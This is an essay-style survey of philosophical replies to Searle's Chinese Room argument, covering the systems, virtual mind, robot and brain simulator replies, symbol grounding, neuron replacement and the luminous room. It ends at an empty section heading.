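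The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad denied that chess can be played without a player. In his view, there are then only movements of symbols that we can interpret as chess. Most people would probably side with Perlis about chess, since we readily say that a computer has won a game. It is less clear that understanding works the same way. A game of chess may require only a sequence of legal moves, but the two sides disagree about whether understanding requires only a sequence of good answers.

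Patrick Hayes, another computer scientist, argued that the man is not really running the program. A computer's physical construction causes it to take the next step, whereas the man reads a rule and decides to obey it, and could stop at any time. To test a man who has memorised everything, Hayes suggested asking him in English how it's going while he works on a Chinese question. If he tells you to shut up because he is trying to keep track of the rules, he is only simulating a computer that runs the program, as programmers do when they check their code with a pencil. Hayes could imagine the rules controlling the man so completely that he really did run the program. But the man would then be in a kind of trance, with something else controlling his voice, and it would be natural to describe this as a second personality.

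Block, another participant, was not convinced. He thought that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way of being caused to follow them, and that a man who says "Shut up" is still running the program, though badly. Harnad's objection was more damaging. If computationalists make an exception for a man because he has a mind of his own, they give up the principle that made their theory attractive, that it doesn't matter what runs the program. Hayes answered that a theory meant to explain minds can't take a mind for granted in the machinery. That is a fair requirement for an explanation, but it doesn't obviously affect whether a program is running.

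### The virtual mind reply

According to the virtual mind reply, running a program for Chinese might create a mind that is neither the man nor the whole system of man, rules and paper. Supporters compare this mind to a character in a video game, which is virtual in the sense that it exists because a program is running. A single console can run a game with one clever character who speaks Chinese and one stupid character who speaks only English. Neither character is the console, since the console is not both clever and stupid.

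Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, suggested a version of this as soon as Searle's article appeared, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Tim Maudlin later argued in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", or separate minds that exist at the same time in one physical system. Maudlin's main aim in that paper, however, was to attack computationalism's account of consciousness. Chalmers described the man as a "demon" who merely facilitates the causal process, and whose own consciousness is irrelevant. He thought we might regard the room as two mental systems in the same physical space, with the demon's experiences arising from one organisation and the Chinese speaker's from a quite different one.

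The reply changes the claim that Searle has to refute. In the narrow argument, the claim was that there is a program P such that whatever runs it understands, or ∃P ∀x (x runs P → x understands), and the man was the counterexample. Supporters of the systems reply keep this claim but say that x is the whole system, not the man. Memorising the rules looked like a good answer to the systems reply because it makes the man the whole system, so he is x again and still doesn't understand.

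Supporters of the virtual mind reply make a different claim, that running P creates *something* that understands:

∃P ∀x (x runs P → ∃y (x's running P creates y ∧ y understands))

The man is still x, but the claim no longer implies that x understands anything. It implies that some y does. To refute it, Searle would have to show that for any program P, something could run P without creating anything that understands:

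∀P ∃x (x runs P ∧ ¬∃y (x's running P creates y ∧ y understands))

When the man says he knows no Chinese, he is reporting only on himself. His report isn't evidence about whether something else understands Chinese unless we have some reason to think he would know if it did. Having him memorise the rules doesn't change this, because it only adds the rules to what he carries in his head.

Searle could fairly say that his opponents have changed their position, since someone who says that the computer only creates a being that understands has given up strong AI as he defined it. But a supporter of strong AI loses very little by changing the wording, because the new claim still implies that the right program is enough to bring a mind into existence.

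### One program, two people

Cole gave the most detailed argument that, if the program creates understanding, the one who understands is someone other than the man. He noticed that discussions of the room rarely include the conversation itself. Schank's programs answered a few questions about customers in restaurants, which anyone might have answered in the same way. A program that could pass for a person would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" If Searle is the man in the room, the answers would not be about him. He may have had toast that morning, while the Chinese answer mentions rice porridge. His memories, opinions and character have no influence on the answers, apart from the industriousness that keeps him working.

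Cole then imagined a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers might come from someone who calls herself Mei, remembers growing up in Chengdu, dislikes the sea and says she can't read Korean. The Korean answers might come from someone who calls himself Jun-ho, remembers his father's fishing boat in Busan, misses the sea and says he knows no Chinese. One man, following one set of rules, produces both sets of answers.

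The argument then goes as follows:

1. If the answers express real understanding, Mei understands Chinese and not Korean, and Jun-ho understands Korean and not Chinese.
2. Nobody can both understand Korean and not understand it, so Mei and Jun-ho are not the same person.
3. The room contains only one man, and the man, rules and paper make up only one system.
4. Therefore Mei and Jun-ho can't both be the man, and they can't both be the system.

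One of them could still be the system and the other not, but nothing about the set-up favours either, so choosing would be arbitrary. Cole concluded that minds and persons are more abstract than the physical systems that produce them. This is a problem for the systems reply as well as for Searle, since the system as a whole can't have grown up only in Chengdu and only in Busan.

The argument depends on the "if" in its first step. A novelist can write letters from two characters who have incompatible memories and no language in common without bringing two people into existence, and Mei and Jun-ho might be characters in the same sense. A supporter of virtual minds could point out that the novelist understands both sets of letters, while the man in the room understands neither, so any understanding can't be his. There may, however, be no understanding at all. Cole's case shows how many minds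 the program would create if it created any, and that none of them would be the man's, but it is no reason to think that the program creates minds.

### Harnad, Penrose and the charge of begging the question

Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's article, originally thought the systems reply was right but later became one of the few prominent defenders of Searle's argument. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) compared the argument to a periscope. Normally, a person can't find out whether another being has a mind by becoming that being. Computationalism allows an exception because, if only the program matters, a person can run it and see whether they understand Chinese. Harnad thought computationalists could avoid the argument's conclusion only by saying that it does matter what runs the program, or that the mental states are not conscious.

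He dismissed a second mind in the man's head as ad hoc speculation of a kind that could be used to defend even creationism. In the 1992 debate, he remarked that things like early abuse usually cause multiple personality, and that nobody has ever developed it by memorising a lot of meaningless symbols. He also rejected the idea that the man understands Chinese unconsciously. We may sometimes dial a phone number that we can't recall, he argued, but exchanging letters with a pen pal for a lifetime in that way would be more like sleepwalking, which is not what anyone means by understanding a language.

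The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose imagined the room expanded to the size of India, with the inhabitants doing the processing. According to the encyclopedia, he found it very implausible that a person's work on the program could come with a "disembodied" understanding that didn't affect that person's own consciousness.

An earlier thought experiment by Cole suggests why this might not be so strange. Suppose that each neuron in your brain is conscious and knows what it is doing. It notices when its neighbours squirt chemicals at it, and it squirts some back. Cole thought that such neurons would find it implausible that this squirting produced a further person who understood English. They would be wrong, and your understanding would have no effect on the consciousness of any of them. If the neurons thought only in Chinese, you would still speak English. The example shows that the inhabitants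 of Penrose's India would be poor judges of whether India understood anything, though it doesn't show that India would.

Perlis accused Searle of begging the question, just as Searle had accused the supporters of the systems reply. According to computationalism, running the program produces a mind at a higher level, so a computationalist expects the man at the lower level to notice nothing, which is what happens in the thought experiment. To argue against the theory, Searle has to add that no other mind is present, and Perlis found no support for this beyond Searle's opinion. He thought Searle might as well have skipped the thought experiment and just asserted that manipulating symbols never amounts to understanding.

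Harnad replied that Searle's argument was never a proof. It starts from a theory that seems plausible and draws a consequence that seems absurd, which is evidence against the theory. He admitted that the man might conceivably have a second mind, but found this no more believable than a stone understanding Chinese. Perlis answered that he was not trying to prove computationalism. He argued that it could be implausible and still true, and that Searle had claimed to show it was false.

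Perlis is right about the logic. Harnad's periscope lets us check whether the person running the program understands Chinese, but not whether a mind that this person creates, and whose thoughts they don't share, understands it. Searle could appeal to his general claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, which would rule out understanding in the man, the system and any virtual mind. But if he needs that claim to show that nobody else in the room understands Chinese, he can't also use the room to support the claim.

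In *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room. Part 1*, Restrepo (2012) argued against the "virtual consensus" among Searle's critics that the man is irrelevant, and held that the man's mental properties are what matter. But a defence of this kind has to explain why a mind created by the man's work would have to show up in his own mind.

Copeland, Haugeland and Maudlin give good reasons not to infer from the man's ignorance of Chinese that nothing in the room understands it. Those reasons are not evidence that something does, so the critics have proved less than some of them think. The idea of a virtual mind shows where understanding could be if a program produced it, but we would still need some other reason to believe that a program had.

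Harnad thought the systems reply was right about one thing. In his view, Searle had shown that a mind can't be only a running program, but had not ruled out that running a program is part of what a mind does. Copeland rejected Searle's argument but still believed its conclusion was true of SAM, Schank's restaurant program.

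## Whether a body or a simulated brain would supply meaning

Some critics accept that nothing in the original room understands Chinese, but they attribute this to Searle's choice of machine, which only exchanges written symbols with the people outside. Some would give the computer a body, and others would have it simulate a Chinese speaker's brain cell by cell. Searle had heard both proposals before he published his argument, and he thought neither made any difference.

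### The robot reply

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen and eaten one. The man in the room has too, but nothing has ever connected hamburgers with the characters 汉堡 for him. According to the robot reply, which Searle associated with Yale, the remedy is to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera for eyes and program-controlled arms and legs. The robot could then learn as a child does, by seeing and handling hamburgers while people named them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Dennett, Moravec, Rey and the American philosopher Jerry Fodor among those who have endorsed some version of this reply.

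Searle pointed out that the reply is incompatible with strong AI as he defined it, because if a computer needs a camera and arms before it can understand anything, the right program is not enough. The philosopher Tim Crane accepted this. He thought that meaning might begin to arise if the outside world affected the room, but that thinking could then not be simply the manipulation of symbols. This is not a problem for someone who only wants to build a machine that understands, since engineers can add a camera and arms to a computer.

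Searle also denied that the robot would understand anything. He again imagined himself doing the computer's work. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he knows neither fact. Suppose the four-rule book gains a fifth rule: when 0110 appears on the paper tape in the corner, send out 1001. The camera produces 0110 when a hamburger is in view, and 1001 makes the robot's arm reach for it. Searle follows the rule and the robot picks up the hamburger, but he knows only that one row of digits comes after another. To him, the camera's output is "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it.

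If someone asked the robot in Chinese what it could see, it might answer "I see you!" If they telephoned the man and asked him the same question in English, he might, according to the encyclopedia, say "These same four walls." Any understanding of the Chinese question would therefore belong to the robot, not to the man. As with the virtual mind reply, his ignorance is poor evidence that there is no understanding.

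### Causal links to the world

When Searle first presented his argument, many philosophers were coming to accept externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on its causal links to things outside the head. In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a brain in a vat, wired to a computer that generates a virtual world. The brain might produce the sentence "Perhaps I am a brain in a vat." But it has never perceived a real vat, so Putnam held that its word "vat" does not refer to real vats and that the brain can't wonder whether it is in one.

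Not every causal link gives a state meaning. Fire causes smoke, so smoke carries information about fire, but smoke is not about fire in the way that a belief is, because only the belief can be false. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe how philosophers usually account for this difference by also requiring a history of selection or learning, which gives a state a function it can fail to perform. For example, natural selection favoured certain neurons in the visual part of the brain because they respond to edges, so if one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

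If a theory like this is right, Searle's answer to the robot reply misses the point. The meaning of the digits 0110 would depend on what causes them and how the robot came to use them, and the man doesn't need to know either. A person can think about a horse without knowing what her optic nerve is doing, and no cell in the nerve recognises horses. Searle resisted externalism and continued to see meaning as subjective and connected with consciousness. His robot story persuades people who already agree with him about that, but it gives an externalist little reason to change her mind.

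Although Fodor was one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, he granted in his 1980 comment that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. He thought a robot could have beliefs if it had the right kind of causal connection to the world, and that a connection passing through a man in its head was not the right kind. In his view, Searle had found one connection that fails and wrongly concluded that all would. By analogy, a bride and a lamp behind the photographer both help cause a wedding photograph, but only the bride's causal connection to it makes it a picture of her.

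Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were. He also needed to explain why the man would break them, since the man passes on the same symbols in the same order as a chip would. By 1991, according to the encyclopedia, he was instead arguing that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step, with no person in between, so the man in the room isn't running the program. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms he had received, because it implies that the man's intention to carry out the steps is what stops him from doing so. Like the objection Hayes made in the 1992 debate, it makes an exception to the principle that it doesn't matter what runs the program.

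### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad, who defended Searle against the systems reply, thought that the robot reply was on the right track. He used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols could have meaning that doesn't depend on the people who interpret them. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) illustrates it with someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. She looks up 斑马 and finds a definition containing 马 and 条纹, then looks up 马 and finds more characters that she can't read. However long she continues, she will only get from one meaningless shape to another.

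An adult who already speaks English might still make some progress with the dictionary. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and some idea of what people were likely to write about. Harnad thought that learning Chinese as a *first* language this way would be impossible, and that a computer with only symbols faces this task. He added that access to all of Chinese literature would not help, a claim that now bears on language models trained only on text. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still uses a version of his dictionary example to explain why text is ungrounded.

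Harnad's own solution had three stages, which he explained with horses:

1. The system forms copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors. These let it tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are.
2. It learns, perhaps with a neural network, which features reliably distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. It can then give the name "horse" to the right animals.
3. It combines names that it has learned in this way. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded, "zebra" can be defined as a horse with stripes, and the system could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

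The Chinese dictionary also defines 斑马 as a striped horse, but this helps only a reader who already knows what "striped" and "horse" mean.

Harnad was impatient with the advice to connect symbols to the world "in the right way", which he attributed to Fodor. He thought that finding the right way was practically the whole problem of explaining cognition. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar complaint about Harnad's solution. It links the word "horse" to a sensory representation of horses, but that representation is also inside the system, and we still need to know what makes it about horses. Harnad conceded that a copy of a horse's shape no more means a horse than a camera image does. He relied on the causal connection between the animal and the copy, and on the system's history of dealing with such animals. But then the causes and the history give the word its meaning, and the sensory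 format matters much less.

Harnad also noticed that a robot is harder for Searle to imitate than a program, because he can memorise a program but not a camera. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) explains that sensing and moving, unlike computation, depend on the physical device that does them, so Searle could not "become" the robot as he could become a chatbot. He would be only one part of the robot, so his report that he understands nothing doesn't settle whether the robot does. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* draws the similar lesson that Searle's argument leaves his opponents to explain how a system can understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator does not.

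Harnad proposed replacing Turing's test with a "Total Turing Test", which a machine passes only if it can do everything a person can do with objects as well as with words. He thought the symbols of such a machine would be grounded, but that it might still lack the feeling of understanding. It feels like something to understand the sentence "The cat is on the mat", and a robot might talk about cats and find them on mats without feeling anything. In 1990 he wrote that grounding was "no guarantee" of subjective meaning, though it was as close as we could hope to get. By 2024 he was stressing that we can't explain why a machine with all our abilities would need feelings as well. He argued that even if an omniscient deity told us the robot felt something, we still would not know how or why.

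### Cameras and robot bodies in current models

Searle's room handled only text, but many current models handle more than that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "large language model" broadly enough to cover systems that process images and commands to tools. A vision-language model, for example, learns from pictures paired with captions. It converts both into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Training brings the vector for a picture of a dog close to the vector for a caption about one, which links the word "dog" to pictures of dogs. Searle would say that these vectors are just more symbols that mean nothing to the system.

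Coelho Mollo and Millière also doubt that pictures are enough, but for a different reason. They imagine a brain implant called a sensorigraph, which records everything a person perceives and does from birth. Millions of people have one, and a neural network learns to predict the next few seconds of their recordings. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But, like a model trained on text, it would have learned this from a record of other people's dealings with the world, and would never have dealt with a football itself. They conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's states to refer to things. They don't claim that a system understands anything just because its states refer to things.

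Images and bodies are probably not sufficient for meaning. Adding a camera to a finished model gives it new input, but none of its states yet has the function of tracking hamburgers. Whether a body is necessary depends on whether a text-only model can get the right kind of history without one.

A robot that learns by acting has a better claim to meaning than a network that learns from recordings. van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt what it does. A robot that reaches for a cup, knocks it over and then adjusts its grip fits this definition, and it has learned partly from real cups. On a theory that explains content by causes and history, one of its states could come to be about cups, and could be wrong about them. According to the encyclopedia, Ziemke (2016) argued that a robot with layered systems of bodily regulation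 might ground emotion as well as meaning.

A grounded robot might still not understand in Searle's sense, which requires that its states mean something *to the robot*. If causes and history are enough to make a state about something, a robot that has learned to handle cups may already have states about cups. If consciousness is also required, better cameras and more practice with cups would not show that the robot had such states.

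### The water pipes

The brain simulator reply, which Searle associated with Berkeley and MIT, changes the program instead of the body. Schank's program stored facts about restaurants, while the new one would copy the sequence in which neurons fire in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story and answering questions about it. Supporters asked how we can say that the Chinese speaker understands the story if the machine doesn't.

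Searle called this an odd thing for a supporter of strong AI to say, because the theory's attraction had been that we could understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then replaced the baskets of symbols with an elaborate set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons, in the Chinese speaker's brain. When a question arrives, the man looks up which valves to open and close, the water runs through the pipes in the same pattern as the firing in the brain, and a Chinese answer comes out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

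This argument differs from the original, in which the man did all the work and could tell us that he understood nothing. Here he only turns taps, and we have no such report for the pipes, which do most of the work. As the encyclopedia notes, Searle's claim now rests on the intuition that waterworks don't understand, which is close to the intuition behind Leibniz's mill. Kurzweil argued that the same reasoning would show that human beings don't understand anything, because a brain works by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves.

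Searle tried to return to the question of whether the man understands by having him work through the whole pattern of pipes in his imagination. But this repeats the argument in which the man memorises the rule book, and it relies on the same undefended principle that no part of a man can understand something the man himself doesn't.

Searle argued that the pipes fail because they copy only the "formal shadow" of the brain's activity, the pattern of firing, and leave out the causal properties that produce mental states. He didn't say what those properties were. He thought that chemistry quite unlike ours might have them too, and compared this to asking whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. But if nobody knows which properties matter, nobody can be sure that a system of pipes lacks them. Searle said the pipes show that the right pattern is not enough, but they show this only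 if we have already agreed that they don't understand Chinese.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined chips gradually replacing your brain cells, with each chip responding to its inputs exactly as the old cell did. On a view like Searle's, you would go on talking just as you do now, except that you would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". Your words would become noises that the circuits caused you to make. Cole and Foelber (1984) and Chalmers (1996) also discussed gradual replacement.

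The encyclopedia combines the idea with the Chinese Room. A man called Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time. When the first one fails, surgeons install an artificial neuron beside it. Whenever the neighbouring cells stimulate the artificial neuron, a light goes on in Searle's room. Searle works valves and switches according to his instructions, and a radio signal makes the artificial neuron release the chemicals the healthy cell would have released. Neither Otto nor Searle knows about this arrangement. As the disease spreads, Searle takes over more of Otto's neurons.

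After the first operation, one tiny link in Otto's brain passes through a man who has no idea what it is for, but nobody would say that Otto had stopped understanding his own language. This is a problem for Fodor's first reply, because a causal chain can sometimes include a man and still support understanding.

If the disease destroys every neuron, Searle will be running Otto's whole brain by following instructions. If Otto still understands what people say to him, Searle's work can sustain an understanding that Searle doesn't share. If Otto doesn't, he must have lost his understanding either suddenly or gradually.

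A sudden loss of understanding is hard to believe. It would mean that Otto understood everything with, say, half his neurons replaced and nothing after one more operation, even though the new device did the same job as the cell it replaced.

A gradual loss is easier to accept. A man whose hair falls out one strand at a time does go bald, although no single hair makes the difference, so Otto could lose his understanding even if we can't name the step at which he loses it. The difficulty is that partway through, Otto supposedly understands only half of what he used to, yet he explains a joke as well as he ever did and insists that he gets it. Chalmers made the corresponding argument about conscious experience, finding it implausible that a rational person's experience could fade almost to nothing while he went on sincerely describing it as vivid.

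Nobody else could detect the loss. Each device affects its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so Otto would pass every test he would have passed before. Otto might not be able to detect it either. If he noticed with alarm that his words were turning into noise, his alarm could not change how any surviving neuron fired. Searle held that mental states are features of the brain, but it is hard to see which feature of Otto's brain this alarm could be.

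These considerations make it more plausible that Otto keeps his understanding, but they don't prove it, because he might lose it in a way that nobody can detect. The story also assumes that a device copies everything important about a neuron if it copies the neuron's effects on other neurons, and Searle could say that he denies exactly this.

Searle could also accept that a patient with a brain made of chips understands, and attribute this to the chips' physical powers rather than their program. He allowed that silicon might be able to think. He responded similarly to what he called the "many mansions" reply, which holds that engineers will one day build devices with whatever causal powers a mind needs. He objected only that this changed strong AI from a definite claim about computation into a name for whatever artificially produces a mind. This response fits less well in Otto's case, where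 the pattern of firing depends on a man who operates valves by following a rulebook.

### The combination reply

By the end of his illness, Otto is much like the robot in the combination reply. That robot has a brain-shaped computer in its skull that simulates every synapse of a human brain, and it behaves exactly like a person. We are to judge the whole robot, not just the computer. Searle agreed that it would be rational, and even irresistible, to believe that this robot had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it.

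But Searle thought that the simulated synapses were irrelevant to why we would believe the robot had a mind. We would believe it because the robot looked and acted like us, without needing to know what was in its skull. He compared the robot with apes and dogs, which we credit with mental states because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and because their eyes, noses and skin show that they are made of similar stuff to ourselves. If we found out that a man inside the robot was matching meaningless symbols by following rules, we would see the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". Searle thought we should react the same way if we found a computer running a program.

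People might not react like that, and it is unclear whether they should. A woman who learned after thirty years of marriage that her husband had a computer in his skull might be horrified and still believe he had understood her.

Searle's reason was that we stop attributing a mind to something once we can explain its behaviour without one. But neuroscientists may one day explain everything people do by the firing of their neurons, and nobody would conclude that people understand nothing. Searle could answer that we know from our own case that brains produce understanding, and that a dog's brain is enough like ours for us to be confident that dogs have minds. That is a good reason to be more confident about a dog than about the robot, but it doesn't justify confidence that the robot has no mind unless the Chinese Room has already shown that a program can't produce one.

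## What behaviour and intuition can show about understanding

We judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, and some critics of Searle think we should judge machines the same way. Searle thought that a machine's behaviour could mislead us, but other critics answer that his intuitions about the Chinese Room could also be misleading.

### The other minds reply

The other minds reply, which Searle associated with Yale, starts from the claim that we know other people understand Chinese only by their behaviour. If a computer can pass the same tests, anyone who credits other people with understanding must also credit the computer with it. Turing's position was close to this. Descartes held a similar view about speech, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought that anything that could speak had a mind and that anything that couldn't, including animals,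 had none.

Searle thought the other minds reply deserved only a short answer. The issue, he wrote, is what he is attributing to other people when he says that they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He argued that it can't be just computation and the right output, because those can exist without the mental state. He added that it was no answer "to feign anesthesia", by which he meant pretending that we have no mental states ourselves. Psychologists, he said, presuppose that minds are real and knowable, just as physicists do with physical objects.

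Searle distinguished the evidence for understanding from understanding itself. A doctor may diagnose measles from a rash, but the disease is an infection, and a make-up artist could paint the same rash on a healthy child. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks understanding is nothing more than behaviour, but many of Searle's opponents don't think that. Functionalists care about how a system produces its answers, and Block even imagined a machine that could pass the Turing test by looking up stored replies, without understanding anything.

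But the reply can also be a claim about evidence, which Searle's distinction doesn't answer. A rash is good evidence of measles even though it isn't measles, and a doctor who accepts it as evidence in one child needs a reason to reject it in the next. Searle's reason for rejecting the computer's behaviour as evidence was that a formal program produces it. As with the robot in the combination reply, this matters only if the Chinese Room has already shown that programs can't produce understanding.

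### Visitors from another planet

Suppose that aliens land and learn within a month to converse in Chinese. Searle credits dogs and apes with minds for two reasons, their behaviour and their bodily similarity to us, and only the first applies to the aliens. If their heads turn out to contain green slime, like those of Searle's Martians, we can't know from our own case what slime can do.

Searle called it an empirical question whether Martians with a different chemistry could have mental states, but it is hard to see what experiment would answer it. A chemist could learn how their brains react to sound and light, but not whether those reactions amount to understanding, so we would have to go by what the Martians said and did. According to the encyclopedia, it might be risky to offend them by withholding judgement until after a brain scan or a post-mortem.

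If behaviour is enough for aliens, Searle has to explain why it isn't enough for computers. He held that we should stop assuming a mind once we know that a formal program produces the behaviour and that the physical properties of the material are irrelevant. Finding a program in the aliens' slime would not be enough, since he thought that human brains run programs too. We would also have to know that the slime's physical properties didn't matter. Searle could reply that we know this about computers, because engineers could run the same program on other materials. But this shows only that the material is irrelevant to running the program, and the dispute is about whether it is also irrelevant to understanding.

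The encyclopedia reports that the psychologist Steven Pinker cited a science fiction story in which aliens with anatomy quite unlike ours discover that human heads are full of meat and can't believe that we think.

### Whether evolution could have produced understanding

Searle held that the understanding we attribute to other people is more than a complicated set of dispositions to behave, and in his later work he connected it with consciousness. This makes understanding hard to detect even in human beings. In the encyclopedia's example, someone hears the question "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and answers "12", and nobody else would ever notice anything wrong, even though the person's conscious experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14.

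The encyclopedia also raises a biological objection. Natural selection acts on what organisms do, so an animal that finds food and avoids predators will tend to leave more offspring, whatever goes on in its mind. On Searle's view, a system could behave exactly as people do without understanding anything. Natural selection could not favour people who understood over such creatures, so it seems mysterious that understanding evolved at all.

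This objection is weaker than it appears. Natural selection acts only on variants that occur. Our ancestors probably never competed with creatures that behaved exactly as they did but understood nothing. Their competitors may have understood less and behaved less cleverly, in which case understanding would have been an advantage.

The possibility of a substitute also does not show that understanding has no effect on behaviour. A dialysis machine can clean a patient's blood, but healthy kidneys clean blood too. Understanding may cause a Chinese speaker to give the right answer, even if a rule book causes the same answer in the room. Searle still needs to explain why evolution produced understanding and not some other mechanism with the same effects. He could say that nerve tissue happens to produce understanding when it controls behaviour this complicated, but without knowing which properties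 of the tissue are responsible, he would be guessing.

### Dennett's intuition pump

Block objected in 1980 that Searle's argument relied on intuitions that certain things don't think. He thought evidence could sometimes overrule such intuitions. If some robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind as us, he argued, we might have to adjust our concept of understanding, much as biologists adjusted their concept of fish to exclude whales. Searle insisted in 1990 that his argument had "nothing to do with common sense" and relied on the distinction between syntax and semantics. But he also used the Chinese Room to support his claim about syntax and semantics, and that thought experiment depends on what seems obvious to us.

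Dennett (1980), in *The milk of human intentionality*, called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", a thought experiment that is good at persuading people of a conclusion, whether or not it gives them a reason to believe it. Dennett liked to use intuition pumps himself and objected only to misleading ones. He thought Searle's story discouraged people from thinking about the program. To pass for a Chinese speaker, the program would need a memory, a great deal of knowledge about the world and some way of working out why a joke is funny. Dennett later argued that once we imagine all this, it is no longer obvious that nothing in the room understands the joke.

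We can test Dennett's charge by changing the details of the program. Hardly anyone would say that the four-rule book about burnt hamburgers understands anything. If the program brings up last week's conversation, comments that you sound tired and gives a different opinion of a film after you explain your reasons, more people will hesitate to deny that it understands. But the man can't read a word of Chinese, however good the program is. The charge therefore does little to weaken the intuition that he doesn't understand, and more to weaken the intuition that nothing else does.

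The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one. A plausible opposite to the Chinese Room is Cole's thought experiment, in which conscious neurons can't believe that their releasing neurotransmitters produces a person who understands English.

### The time needed for one reply

Searle describes a man who gets good at following the rules, which suggests that he could answer a question in an afternoon. A rough calculation shows how misleading this is. Dennett cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose that the program needs as many operations as a brain would, that a Chinese speaker would take five seconds to reply, and that the man can carry out one operation per second without ever stopping to sleep. The reply then requires 5 × 10¹⁵ operations.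 There are about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so the man needs

5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 160 million years.

By one estimate, the man in Searle's room would need more than 150 million years, roughly the time since the Jurassic, to produce a five-second reply. At Moravec's rate of 50,000 years for each second of conversation, the same reply would take 250,000 years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 600 because nobody knows how much computation a conversation requires, but we cannot picture a man working for either length of time.

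Dennett thought that speed mattered to intelligence. He compared two machines that run the same program, one a million times slower than the other. The slow one would need more than eleven days to do what the fast one does in a second, so it could never steer a body across a busy road. Dennett argued that the fast machine therefore has causal powers that the slow one lacks, and that we might call it a mind for this reason. How fast a mind must be depends on its surroundings. In a universe where everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

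Maudlin disagreed, holding, according to the encyclopedia, that even extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. This seems right about understanding, since someone who takes a month to answer a letter may have understood it perfectly. Dennett's argument is better suited to practical intelligence, which depends on acting in time.

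Even if speed has nothing to do with understanding, the room's slowness is a problem for Searle. Pinker argued that Searle slows the computation so much that people no longer think of it as understanding, because the understanding they are used to is much faster. Our reluctance to say the room understands may then be partly a reaction to something irrelevant. Searle could remove this influence by imagining a man who works a quadrillion times faster. That man still wouldn't know any Chinese, but if the room chatted with people in real time, they might find it harder to deny that the room as a whole understood them.

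### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, made a similar point with an example from physics. Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers at the University of California, San Diego, were replying to Searle in the same issue of *Scientific American*. They imagined someone objecting to James Clerk Maxwell's proposal of 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

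1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of luminance nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of light nor sufficient for it.

To support the third premise, the objector describes a man in a dark room who pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, so there should be light. But the room stays dark, and the objector finds it inconceivable that anyone could make light just by moving forces around.

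Maxwell was right, and the man is producing waves of the same kind as light, but he is moving the magnet too slowly to make visible light, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If he pumps it once a second, each wave is about 300,000 kilometres long, about three quarters of the distance to the Moon. A wave of visible light is less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. The waves are also much too weak for the human eye. In the 1860s, Maxwell could have said that the room was full of light too feeble to see, but the Churchlands thought that people would have laughed at him. The only way to settle the matter was to investigate whether electromagnetic waves behave as light does.

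The Churchlands thought that supporters of AI should answer Searle in the same way. The room may look "semantically dark", but this doesn't show that manipulating symbols can never produce meaning, especially when we know so little about what meaning is. They compared Searle to Bishop Berkeley, who could not see how waves in the air could be sound. They agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and thought his claim that syntax is insufficient for semantics might even be true, but they objected that he couldn't know this from the thought experiment.

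Searle replied that the analogy fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects that scientists can investigate, whereas symbols such as 0 and 1 have none as symbols. If the Churchlands meant the physical effects of the machine running the program, he said, the analogy might work, but it would not help strong AI, which holds that the machine's physical make-up is irrelevant. He also asked which meaning the symbols in the room were supposed to have, since the man could just as well interpret them as chess moves.

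Searle's reply leaves out Chalmers's view that what matters is the pattern of causes and effects in a running machine. Further research might help to answer whether such a pattern can produce understanding.

The two rooms differ in a more serious way. Physicists could measure light and electromagnetic waves independently and check, for example, that both travel at the same speed. We have no such measurement of understanding. Behaviour is the obvious candidate, but Searle and his opponents disagree about what behaviour shows.

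### Whether the man could be wrong about himself

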